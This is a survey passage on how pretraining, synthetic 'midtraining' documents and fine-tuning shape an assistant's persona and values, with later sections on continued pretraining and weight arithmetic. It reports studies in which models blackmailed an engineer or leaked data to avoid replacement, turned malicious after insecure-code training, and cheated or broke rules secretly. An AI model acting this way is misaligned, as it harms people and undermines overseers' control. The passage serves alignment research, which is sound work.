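The mixture of sources explains why a model may not answer, but it explains less about how a model answers, such as whether it is honest, patient or sarcastic. In *The Persona Selection Model*, the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) address this by extending the idea from documents to the characters in them. They credit the basic idea to earlier writers.

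To predict a story, a speech or an argument on a forum, a model has to predict what particular people would write. One proposal is that pretraining therefore teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional figures and AI systems, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose turns the model writes in a conversation. *R$^2$A* (2026) expresses this as the mixture formula with personas in place of sources. It multiplies the probability of each persona in the current context by the probability of the output given that persona, then adds up the results over all personas.

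The persona selection model predicts that training on a reply to a given request should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would reply that way. In several studies that Marks and colleagues discuss, models fine-tuned to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm people. A programmer who secretly adds security holes is more likely to be malicious than one who doesn't, so the code is evidence about character. When the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this effect. That difference would be hard to explain if models learned only the content of the replies.

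Finished assistants still sometimes behave like document predictors. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without a chat template, the model treated them as part of a data file and completed the file. We would expect this if fine-tuning mainly changes predictions for a source that the template identifies. Even inside the template, Claude Opus 4.5 responded with more program code when a user's whole message was a placeholder from a computer program. Other outputs resemble characters from the training text. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer, which post-training seems unlikely to have encouraged.

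Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion but is less specific. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) identified directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Directions found early in pretraining still changed the same traits in the fully trained model. According to *Whether, Not Which* (2026), simple classifiers can detect emotion in a text equally well from the activations of base and instruction-tuned models. Both papers present their results as support for persona selection. But fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and often changes them only slightly, so one would expect it to reuse existing representations whether or not the model simulates characters. Marks and colleagues add that reused representations may also be easier to interpret, in which case researchers would overestimate how common they are.

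Some findings suggest that post-training does more than select. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin toss decided between a harmless task and a harmful one. When heads meant the harmless task, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions of the user's text as well as the Assistant's. Refusal is also hard to explain as selection alone, since the base model's refusal direction had almost no effect in the Instruct model that Du and colleagues tested.

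For these reasons, Marks and colleagues reject the strictest version of the idea, in which fine-tuning only updates a predictor's estimate of who is writing. They leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. At one extreme, the model is a neutral simulator, and any goals in its outputs belong to the characters it simulates. At the other, the model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. In between, the model might have learned a simple mechanism for switching between characters, and that mechanism could pursue an aim that none of the characters has. They think much longer post-training could make persona selection a less accurate description of the model, though they saw no sign of this during 2025.

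The theory is also hard to prove wrong. Marks and colleagues attribute mistakes unlike those humans make, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to the limited ability of the underlying model. They suggest that nonsense strings that defeat safety training exploit faults in the simulation. Either may be correct, but with both explanations available, few kinds of strange behaviour could count against the theory.

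A model that has learned about a character from documents won't necessarily act as that character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compared models pretrained with and without text designed to give the assistant particular values. The models scored similarly until post-training, when most of the difference appeared.

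## Training on documents that describe the assistant

The most direct way to test whether document training can change behaviour is to use documents about the assistant itself. A developer describes how the assistant acts and why, trains a base model on these descriptions, and checks whether the finished model acts accordingly. Several teams ran such tests in 2026. Some found that harmful behaviour almost disappeared, while others found no consistent effect outside a narrow set of questions.

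### How developers make the documents

Developers usually start with a written statement of how the assistant should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. They use a language model to expand the statement into thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, emails and research papers, that present the described behaviour as established fact. They then train a base model on these documents with the ordinary next-token loss and no chat template, before fine-tuning it on conversations.

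Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) describe the writing process in detail in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a shipping trade in which AI clerks assign crews to trading runs under a set of rules called the Charter. For each document, they gave a model a format, a few names and one rule to cover, and the model proposed a topic. One topic was an incident report on a grounded ship, in which a reviewer reconstructs a clerk's unrecorded check of a crew's skill rating. The model then wrote a draft, criticised it and rewrote it from scratch, and a final check rejected documents that got a rule wrong. In training, Baines and colleagues mixed the documents with an equal amount of general text as replay.

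*It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026) uses documents about a constitution in the first of three training stages. The second stage is supervised fine-tuning on answers that another model wrote with the constitution in its prompt. The researchers remove the constitution from these examples before training, so the model has to learn to give such answers without it. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, a judging model checks each answer against the constitution.

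Developers add these documents because example replies don't show why the assistant gives them. A model fine-tuned on conversations in which the assistant refuses to falsify a sales report might learn to be honest, or it might learn only to be careful with sales reports, since both fit the examples equally well. Training the model first on documents that explain the refusal could make it more likely to learn honesty from those examples.

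### Different values from the same examples

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Model Spec Midtraining* with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They first trained one copy on documents that attributed the assistant's cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant stated these preferences.

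After fine-tuning, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents and general instructions, but not the cheese conversations, showed these values less strongly.

The fine-tuning data was identical, so the difference must come from the documents, which changed what the model learned from the same replies. Training on documents can therefore affect how an assistant treats a user. However, the test was easy, because nothing in the later training conflicted with either value.

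Li and colleagues then tested the method on agents. In these tests, the model handles a company's email, learns that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The documents explained why fear of being replaced can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, with no tools and no threat to the model. The table gives the average share of harmful actions.

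| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor this fine-tuning | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Li and colleagues report that neither the documents alone nor the fine-tuning alone came close to this result. That is clearly true for Qwen2.5. But for Qwen3, fine-tuning alone on examples with written reasoning produced 40 of the 47 points of improvement, so the documents mattered less.

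More fine-tuning data narrowed the gap further. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and increased the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Adding the documents improved results at every size, and without them Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as much fine-tuning data to do equally well. But when the examples included reasoning, Qwen3 with enough examples took close to zero harmful actions with or without the documents, so the test could no longer measure a difference. These were single runs, whereas the main comparison averaged four.

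They also compared three versions of the same five rules: the rules alone, the rules with detailed subrules, and the rules with the reasons behind each one. With the rules alone, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. The rate was 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. In Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. The amount of training data was the same for all three versions, so it doesn't explain the differences.

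### Documents and stories about Claude

Anthropic applied related methods to its own models after finding that, in a test, Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspect that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. The persona selection model would lead us to expect this kind of document prediction. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the effect of its safety training depended partly on the name Claude.

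If stories had taught the model to expect bad behaviour from an AI, other stories might correct that expectation. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations. It showed significantly less harmful behaviour than a model that had only the fine-tuning, even though the stories were not about blackmail. A larger set that combined stories with documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

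The fine-tuning in these experiments was generic, so documents can change behaviour without example replies that match them. The remaining 19% is far above what Li and colleagues reached with matching examples, although the tests and models differ.

Training on example replies, without documents, can also greatly reduce harmful behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives considered advice. The average rate of harmful behaviour on three tests fell from 22% to about 1%. This drop depended heavily on the quality of the replies. Without the step in which a model rewrote each reply to fit the constitution better, the rate fell only to 19%. Training on thousands of scenarios close to the test itself, with replies that avoided the harmful action but were not rewritten in this way,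 lowered it only to 15%.

The team also ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller Claude model. The versions trained on the documents started out better and stayed better throughout. However, the tasks were chosen to make the model harmless, so they pushed it in the same direction as the documents. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen during long training on mathematics and code.

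### Knowing the traits and showing them

A model can describe a trait accurately without having it. Google DeepMind measured whether a model could describe traits and whether it had them separately in June 2026, when it tried to train Gemini 3 Flash to have a list of positive traits. It first trained the model on documents describing a world in which Gemini already had these traits, then on conversations in which the assistant showed them.

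The researchers measured stated knowledge by asking open questions such as "What are three important values?" and scoring each point by how well it matched the list. Training on documents raised this score much more than fine-tuning alone did. They measured behaviour with four tests that differed from the training data. In one, another model played a therapy client and tried to get Gemini to confirm the client's delusions. In another, an auditing model spent five turns trying to make Gemini violate a given trait.

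The early versions recalled the traits better but did not reliably show them in conversation. Later versions improved on most of the behavioural tests, and the gains often added to those from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on conversations improved all four.

The researchers spent many weeks training on documents without a positive result, and they changed several things before it worked. For each document, they planned which trait it would cover, how the trait would appear and why the action showed it. They also had a model rewrite each draft, and they replaced the bare list of traits with a fuller text that explained when a trait should give way to something else. They suspect that without the fuller text, a model that keeps reading about situations in which Gemini shows a trait learns to show it everywhere. They did not test these changes one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered.

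Kutasov and colleagues found a closer link between knowledge and behaviour. Among many experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less. But the models had trained on different numbers of document tokens, and more training could improve recall and behaviour independently. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself. In terms of the mixture of characters, the model had learned about Claude from the documents but did not fully write as Claude in conversation.

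The same team tested whether format mattered by turning each document into a conversation in which a user asks a question and the assistant replies with a lightly reworded version of the document. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented less than models trained on the conversations. The difference was much smaller on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when the assistant states facts the model does not yet know, fine-tuning can also teach the model that the assistant makes things up. Gekhman and colleagues tested this suspicion with factual questions.

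Baines and colleagues found the clearest gap between what a model knows and how it behaves. They trained a model on documents about the Charter, then fine-tuned two copies of it on slightly different examples. In ordinary conversation, the copies knew the Charter equally well and claimed equally often to prefer its rules to profit. When they had to assign crews, one copy followed the Charter 90% of the time and the other 13%. A developer who only asked the models about their values would not have noticed the difference.

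### Fictional AIs and OpenAI's negative result

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the many gloomy texts about AI on the web make models behave badly. The documents they used were about AI systems in general, not about the model itself. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of pretraining data and 50 billion of mid-training data, varying only the text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision and acts either well or badly.

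The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. The table shows how often the base models chose the harmful action when the prompt described them as an AI assistant. Tice and colleagues had written documents about scenarios similar to those in only some of the questions.

| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with similar documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
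| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. The effect persisted after fine-tuning and preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two replies. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained with good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Adding a tenth as many documents, only at the very end of training, worked almost as well. In a comparison of post-trained models, those trained this way chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for those given documents throughout training.

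However, these questions closely resemble the training text. For each question in the left-hand column, the training text included about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar scenario chose the good action. The other questions had no such documents, but they used the same two-option format, and the same model had written them about similar dilemmas. Choosing between two written actions also resembles predicting how a document about an AI will continue. A model could do well by learning what such documents usually contain, without acting differently when it has tools and a task to carry out.

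OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents on a much stronger model. Korbak and colleagues started with three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs (some 340 million tokens), another on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs, and the third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks.

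On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copy trained on good examples did best and the copy trained on bad examples did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, partly because all three copies already chose well most of the time. They were smaller still on questions without similar documents.

The ranking did not hold on tests less closely related to the documents. Seven chat tests covered matters such as deception in real ChatGPT conversations and compliance with the Model Spec. On five of them, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad examples scored about the same. On the other two, the copy trained on good examples blackmailed less, and the copy trained on bad examples scored better on concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both copies did at least as well as the one trained without documents. The three copies' average scores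 did not differ significantly on agent tests, which measured secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible programming tasks.

If documents about bad behaviour help as much as documents about good behaviour, the gain can't come from which behaviour they describe. Korbak and colleagues suggest that both kinds make the subject more prominent to the model, which may help it learn good behaviour later. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that after post-training, their model trained with bad examples chose harmful actions less often than the one trained on ordinary web text.

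The result is stronger evidence against this set of documents, which were about fictional AIs and not the model or its Model Spec, than against the whole method. Korbak and colleagues left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect, but this also meant that no fine-tuning examples showed the described behaviour. They used no replay, and they accept that different or more data might have worked. A shortage of documents seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues used far fewer tokens.

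### Compassion for animals

Most tests of this method concern behaviour that developers already train for, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the documents from that of ordinary safety training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested compassion for animals, a value that developers mostly ignore. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 documents linking AI assistants with this value, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. On a test of 26 questions about animal welfare, the copy trained on documents scored 76.8% and the copy trained on answers scored 40.4%.

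The copy trained on documents had 5.12 million relevant training tokens. The other had 0.19 million, because the answers were short and the loss mask excluded the questions. The comparison is therefore between two whole training methods, and part of the gap may reflect the amount of data.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh then fine-tuned both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

| Later instruction examples | Trained on documents | Trained on answers |
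|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

Most of the advantage disappeared after 2,500 examples, and all but half a point after 5,000. But between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, both scores rose, and the score of the copy trained on answers rose by ten points, although nothing in the new data concerned animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the two sets of question-and-answer data differed in structure. The test evidently measures both how compassionate a model is and how well it answers questions, so only the fall from 76.8% to 47.9% clearly shows the effect of the documents fading.

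### Safety mid-training

*Safety Mid-Training* reports gains that persist much better through later training. Zhao and colleagues trained base models on a mix of documents and worked reasoning about harmful and harmless requests, then fine-tuned them. When fine-tuning included no safety examples, Qwen3-4B complied with 7.6% of harmful requests with mid-training and 13.6% without it. After reinforcement learning on general tasks alone, the model with mid-training scored 1.4 points lower on safety than it did when the training also rewarded safety. For the model without mid-training, the difference was 13.2 points.

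But documents contributed little to this. The worked reasoning was in a chat template, a request followed by the assistant's thinking and answer, so the model trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. Zhao and colleagues tested this part alone. The table gives the rate of compliance with harmful requests, averaged over three fine-tuning mixes.

| Mid-training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
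|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7% | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| Worked reasoning | 9.9% | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| Worked reasoning and documents | 9.2% | 5.9% | 3.9% |

Adding the documents changed the rate by less than a point in either direction. Each document was a set of structured notes on a single request, with fields for its goal, the relevant facts and the possible consequences, rather than a description of an assistant's character. The study is therefore weak evidence about learning behaviour from descriptions, though it is good evidence that demonstrations placed in mid-training can last.

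Zhao and colleagues also mid-trained models on the documents from Tice and colleagues. After fine-tuning without safety examples, the three Qwen3 models complied with 28.0%, 14.5% and 18.0% of harmful requests. These rates were higher than those of the models with no mid-training, by margins ranging from slight to clear. The comparison is inexact because the two groups were fine-tuned on replies from different models. The documents also dealt with deception and the pursuit of power, while the tests used requests for things like help with crimes.

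### Explaining the disagreement

The studies of descriptive documents differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Subject of the documents | Fine-tuning on matching behaviour | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The model itself | Yes | Agent tasks | Large gain |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude and fictional AIs | Not in the main test | Blackmail | Large gain |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini | Yes | Chat and agent tasks | Gain on most tests |
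| Tice and colleagues | Fictional AIs | No | Two-option questions | Large gain |
| OpenAI | Fictional AIs | No | Questions, chat and agent tasks | Gain only on questions |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | AI assistants in general | No | Animal welfare questions | Gain lost in later training |

#### Whom the documents are about

A model may apply a description of itself more readily than one of a fictional AI. Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested part of this by writing 5,400 documents about animal welfare that mentioned AI assistants and 5,400 that did not. The documents that mentioned assistants made the model more compassionate, which shows that a link to assistants helps. But neither this experiment nor any other study here compared the model's own name with that of a fictional AI in otherwise identical documents. Kutasov and colleagues used stories about fictional AIs, and these still reduced harmful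 behaviour. This is evidence against a strict version of the idea, in which only descriptions of the model itself would work.

#### Matching examples in fine-tuning

Researchers have tested the role of fine-tuning most thoroughly. Li and colleagues trained models on the documents alone, the examples alone, and both together, and the combination worked best. Baines and colleagues then changed the examples, using the invented shipping trade. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who either follow the Charter or maximise profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both aims led to the same choice of crew. On new cases where the aims conflicted, the models followed the aim in their documents 90% and 92% of the time.

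Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite aim. The share of choices that followed the documents fell from 90% to 13% when the documents favoured the Charter, and from 92% to 46% when they favoured profit.

Bayes' rule helps explain how such a small number of examples could undo so much document training. When both aims lead to the same crew, the example is equally likely under either, so it is no evidence about which aim the clerk has. Only the 164 conflicting examples in the fine-tuning data were evidence, and they all went against the documents. Suppose the documents set the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of the Charter, and each conflicting example is three times as likely if the clerk wants profit. Three examples are then enough to make profit the more likely aim. Training doesn't follow this calculation exactly, but it shows why documents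 can decide between two aims when the examples fit both equally well, and still be outweighed by examples that favour one.

Documents were also a weak substitute for missing examples. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the Charter's seven clauses. Document training raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of following the other two from 19% to 53%, and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. Some of the documents contained worked cases of clerks applying those two clauses. When Baines and colleagues replaced these cases with general descriptions, the gains shrank, so part of what the models had learned from the documents came from the worked cases.

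In a second invented setting, a programming language called Python 4, fine-tuning on some of the rules made the models follow the other rules less often than before. The researchers ran most conditions only once, and both settings are much simpler than real work. Even so, their results fit poorly with those of Kutasov and colleagues, whose Claude experiments found broad improvements from training on documents and then on generic conversations. Generic conversations may contain little evidence against the constitution, whereas the conflicting examples directly contradicted the Charter.

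#### Later training

No study has varied the length of reasoning training alone in a large model, so it is unclear whether length explains OpenAI's result. Brazilek and Tidmarsh varied only length on a small scale, from 2,500 to 5,000 examples. The scaling runs of Li and colleagues add more examples of the desired behaviour, so they show when documents become unnecessary but not when the documents' effect wears off.

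*Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) tested the effect of the kind of later training more directly. A model trained on documents about compassion for animals scored 60.2% on 30 English questions. Fine-tuning it on 5,000 general helpfulness examples lowered the score to 35.7%, while fine-tuning on 5,000 programming examples left it at 65.2%, which was not a statistically significant change. The number of examples therefore can't explain the loss by itself. But the helpfulness data also lowered the score on a wider test of moral reasoning from 58.0% to 46.4%, while the programming data raised it to 71.9%. The helpfulness data may have taught the model to discuss moral questions less fully in general. The study had no control model that had never trained on the documents, so the results can't distinguish this from the loss of a particular value.

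Baines and colleagues compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous shipping cases. Documents about the Charter raised the share of Charter choices over a control model by 34 points with fine-tuning and by 8 points with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing first, it sometimes quoted phrases from the Charter documents and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. This resembles OpenAI's finding and makes reinforcement learning a plausible cause of it. Anthropic got the contrary result using reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, and neither company has published a run with the other's kind of training.

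#### Closeness of the tests

OpenAI tested this explanation in one experiment by giving the same three models some tests that resembled the training documents and some that didn't. The effect was clear on questions like those in the documents and inconsistent on the other tests. The similarity between tests and documents can also explain why Tice and colleagues saw such large changes, since all their questions had the same form.

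The distance between the tests and the training text can't explain why OpenAI's results differed from those in the studies by Li and Kutasov, whose agent tests were also far from the training text. The documents in those studies gave reasons for the behaviour and described the assistant's character, and the comparison of bare rules with explained rules suggests that reasons help a model apply what it has learned in new situations. OpenAI's documents also explained why the fictional AI made its choice, so reasons alone are not enough. An experiment that could separate these causes would train OpenAI's model on documents about its own Model Spec, with and without matching examples, and then give it the same reasoning training.

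## Why the order of the stages matters

Developers usually train a model on documents first and on example replies afterwards. The later stage can undo part of what the earlier one did, so the same two datasets can produce different models depending on their order. An earlier stage can also prepare a model for a later one without immediately improving the model's scores.

### Gains that appear only after fine-tuning

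Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, looked for hidden improvements of this kind. They took checkpoints from a single pretraining run of OLMo-1B, a model with about 1 billion weights, and fine-tuned each one separately. Some of the fine-tuning sets contained 6,000 examples of one task, such as MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They also fine-tuned every checkpoint on a general collection of instructions, and compared all the checkpoints before and after fine-tuning.

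On HellaSwag, where a model must choose the most plausible continuation of a scene, the base model improved early in pretraining and then levelled off. Fine-tuning did not improve its score at any checkpoint. On MNLI, the base model's score stayed flat throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, later checkpoints scored higher than earlier ones, up to about step 424,000.

Sun and Dredze conclude that pretraining had improved the model in a way that showed only after fine-tuning. A base model might, for example, get better at comparing two sentences without learning which label MNLI uses for each case. A second result supports this conclusion. After fine-tuning, early checkpoints did well only if the test prompt matched the format of the fine-tuning examples, while later checkpoints did equally well with a plain instruction.

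The contrast between the two tasks is less clear than it looks, because the models tested on MNLI had trained on MNLI examples, while those tested on HellaSwag had trained only on general instructions. All the checkpoints also come from one run of one small model. "Further pretraining" here means more of the same text, so the study doesn't show that text from a new domain has the same hidden benefit. Still, the results give developers a reason to fine-tune a trial model before they reject a dataset based on the base model's scores.

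### Adapting DeepSeek-V4 to operations research

A more practical case comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning problems such as assigning nurses to shifts. A model in this field turns a description of a business problem into variables, constraints and a quantity to maximise or minimise. It then writes a program for a solver, the software that finds the best solution. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how a team adapted the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash to this work.

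The team first sorted 1,456 of the original model's failures by type. In about 28%, the model set up the problem with a different mathematical structure from the reference solution. In 24%, the program did not run or broke the required output format. One answer failed because the model put formatting marks around code that the testing software tried to run directly. In another 12.5%, the model mishandled quantities that must be whole numbers. In one staffing problem, it allowed fractions of a worker and got 28,125 instead of 28,250.

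Five worked examples in the prompt cut formatting and programming errors from 199 to 59. Errors involving fractional workers remained, even when the model had sixteen attempts. The team reasoned that supervised fine-tuning should handle errors that examples in the prompt can fix, and continued pretraining the rest.

The continued pretraining mix was mostly texts on operations research, along with mathematics, code and general English. Fine-tuning used about 10,000 examples. The table gives the results on two tests. The first checks whether the program finds the right optimum, and the second checks whether the problem has the right structure.

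| Model | Right optimum | Right structure |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.5% | 34.3% |
| Original, five examples in the prompt | 78.2% | 71.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | 65.9% | 48.7% |
| Continued pretraining, then fine-tuning | 71.2% | 59.4% |

With the same fine-tuning data and settings, continued pretraining added 5 points on the first test and 11 on the second. The larger gain on structure fits the team's plan. However, fine-tuning alone improved structure by 14 points, so continued pretraining was not the only stage that reduced structural errors. These totals also don't show which errors each stage removed.

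The second row weakens the case that continued pretraining added new knowledge. With five examples in its prompt, the original model did better than either trained version did on its own, so it must already have had much of the ability. Many of the documents also contained a problem followed by an explained solution and working code, so they demonstrated the task as well as describing the field. The model trained on them also had more practice in total. The experiment is good evidence that this order works, but weaker evidence that the two stages had different effects.

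### Training a chat model on plain documents

Someone who wants a chat model to know about recent events might train it directly on new articles instead of starting from the base model, but this can make it worse at following instructions. In *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024) trained the chat version of Llama 3 8B on news published between December 2023 and September 2024. Before this training, the model followed every instruction in 35.3% of IFEval prompts. That fell to 29.2% after 100 million tokens of news, 26.8% after 500 million and 22.6% after a billion.

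News articles contain no user turns, replies or end-of-turn markers, so the loss doesn't reward the model for keeping the predictions that make it answer requests. Training on news articles can also reverse the earlier fine-tuning, because fine-tuning moves the model away from the weights that best predict ordinary documents, and training on ordinary documents moves it back.

A simplified model shows how this could happen. Suppose that along one direction in the space of weights, the loss on the news is ½h(θ − θ\*)², where θ\* is the best value for predicting news and h describes how steeply the loss rises on either side of it. Each small step of gradient descent with learning rate η shrinks the distance to θ\* by the same proportion. After K steps, the remaining fraction is c = (1 − ηh)^K. If the chat model starts at a distance Δ from the base model and both train on the same news, then

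new chat model = new base model + cΔ

The difference Δ made the model an assistant, and direct training keeps only the fraction c of it. If c is 0.6, 40% of the difference is lost. Training on more news takes more steps and makes c smaller, which matches the steady fall in IFEval scores. The difference survives in directions that hardly affect the prediction of news, because h is near zero there. Real loss functions are far less regular, so this explains why the scores fall but not by how much.

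#### Lost format or lost knowledge

A chat model that scores worse after continued pretraining may have lost knowledge, or it may only have stopped formatting its answers correctly. Jindal and colleagues scored the mathematics test GSM8K in two ways, one of which required a fixed answer format. The original chat model got 75% on both. After training on a billion tokens of news, it got 68% with the lenient scoring and 55% with the strict scoring. About two-thirds of the 20-point fall under strict scoring was therefore due to format, and the rest came from the model getting somewhat worse at the problems themselves. Its score on MMLU, a test of academic questions, rose slightly from 63.8% to 65.5%.

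Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025) report a more extreme case in *IKnow*. They trained all the weights of the chat model Llama 3.2 3B on a set of news articles, then asked it questions about them. Its score for overlap with the reference answers fell from 34.7 to 0.2. If the model had only failed to learn from the articles, its score would have stayed near 34.7, so it must have stopped producing usable answers.

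This collapse was not typical. Plain documents can ruin a chat model, but the outcome depends on the model, the text and how freely the weights can change. The same treatment barely changed Llama's score on questions about scientific papers, and it did not harm another chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the news questions. When the researchers trained a small LoRA addition instead of all the weights, Llama's score on the news questions rose to 37.2.

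### Repairing the model by weight arithmetic

Jindal and colleagues propose a repair that needs no example replies. It requires the weights of the base model and of the chat model that a developer made from it. Subtracting the first from the second, weight by weight, gives the total change that fine-tuning and any later post-training made. The next step is to train the base model, rather than the chat model, on the new documents. The last step adds the saved difference to the result:

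repaired model = new base model + (chat model − base model)

Suppose one weight is 2.0 in the base model and 2.5 in the chat model. If training on news moves the base model's weight to 2.1, the repaired model's weight is 2.1 + 0.5 = 2.6. This arithmetic takes very little computation, even for billions of weights. In the simplified model above, it restores all of Δ, whereas direct training would keep only cΔ.

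The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B with a billion tokens of news.

| Model | IFEval | MMLU | GSM8K, any format | GSM8K, fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 35.3% | 63.8% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| Chat model trained on news | 22.6% | 65.5% | 68.0% | 55.4% |
| Base model trained on news | 9.8% | 63.6% | 47.1% | 39.0% |
| The same base model, repaired | 37.5% | 67.5% | 73.2% | 49.5% |

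On IFEval, the repaired model did slightly better than the original chat model, without fine-tuning on any new examples. It also recovered most of the mathematics score, but not the fixed format, where it did even worse than the chat model trained directly on news. The saved difference came from fine-tuning a base model that has since changed, so not every habit is guaranteed to transfer.

None of these benchmarks tested knowledge of the news. The experiment shows that the repaired model kept the chat model's older abilities, but not how well it could use the news it was trained on. The recovery also doesn't show whether direct training had destroyed knowledge or only format, because the repair starts from the base model and never uses the damaged chat model.

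Jindal and colleagues found that the saved difference can also work on related models. Adding the difference from Llama 3.1 to the base version of Llama 3 gave an average score of 64.3% across their benchmarks, compared with 62.9% for Llama 3's own chat version. The method worked less well on the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen models. Adding the difference from Qwen 2.5 raised the Qwen 2 base model's score from 48.1% to 48.5%, while Qwen 2's own chat version scored 49.7%. They acknowledge that the method works less consistently on small models.

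#### When the base model is not available

Some developers release only the chat model. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Phi-4 and offer a method that works without a base model. They turn the documents into conversations and use those for supervised fine-tuning. In one version, the user's turn contains a sentence with a phrase missing, and the reply supplies the phrase. In another, the user asks for the relations stated in a sentence, or gives the relations and asks for the sentence.

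When training updated all of Llama's weights, the model scored 35.6 on the news questions after training on the missing-phrase version and 36.8 after the relations version, compared with 0.2 after plain documents. Across both models, both datasets and both ways of training, the conversational versions did better than plain documents in 19 of 24 comparisons. The five exceptions were all among the six comparisons for Llama trained with LoRA. Most of the gains were small, and the researchers ran each setting only once. The conversational format seems to matter most when training would otherwise damage the model.

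### Moving what a base model has learned into a chat model

The terms of the repair can also be arranged differently:

repaired model = chat model + (new base model − base model)

The result is exactly the same, but the formula now describes taking what the base model learned from the documents and adding it to the chat model. Shadow-FT (2025) works this way. According to *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (Guerra, Paes and colleagues, 2026), the argument for Shadow-FT is based on two observations. Further fine-tuning of a chat model often helps little or does harm, and a chat model's weights are very similar to those of its base model. An update learned on the base model should therefore still fit the chat model.

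Guerra and colleagues tested this on plain documents, using about 17,000 Portuguese reports on drilling oil and gas wells. For both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they trained one LoRA adapter on the chat model and another on the base model, then added the second to the chat model. They scored the resulting models' answers to questions about drilling by how close they were in meaning to reference answers.

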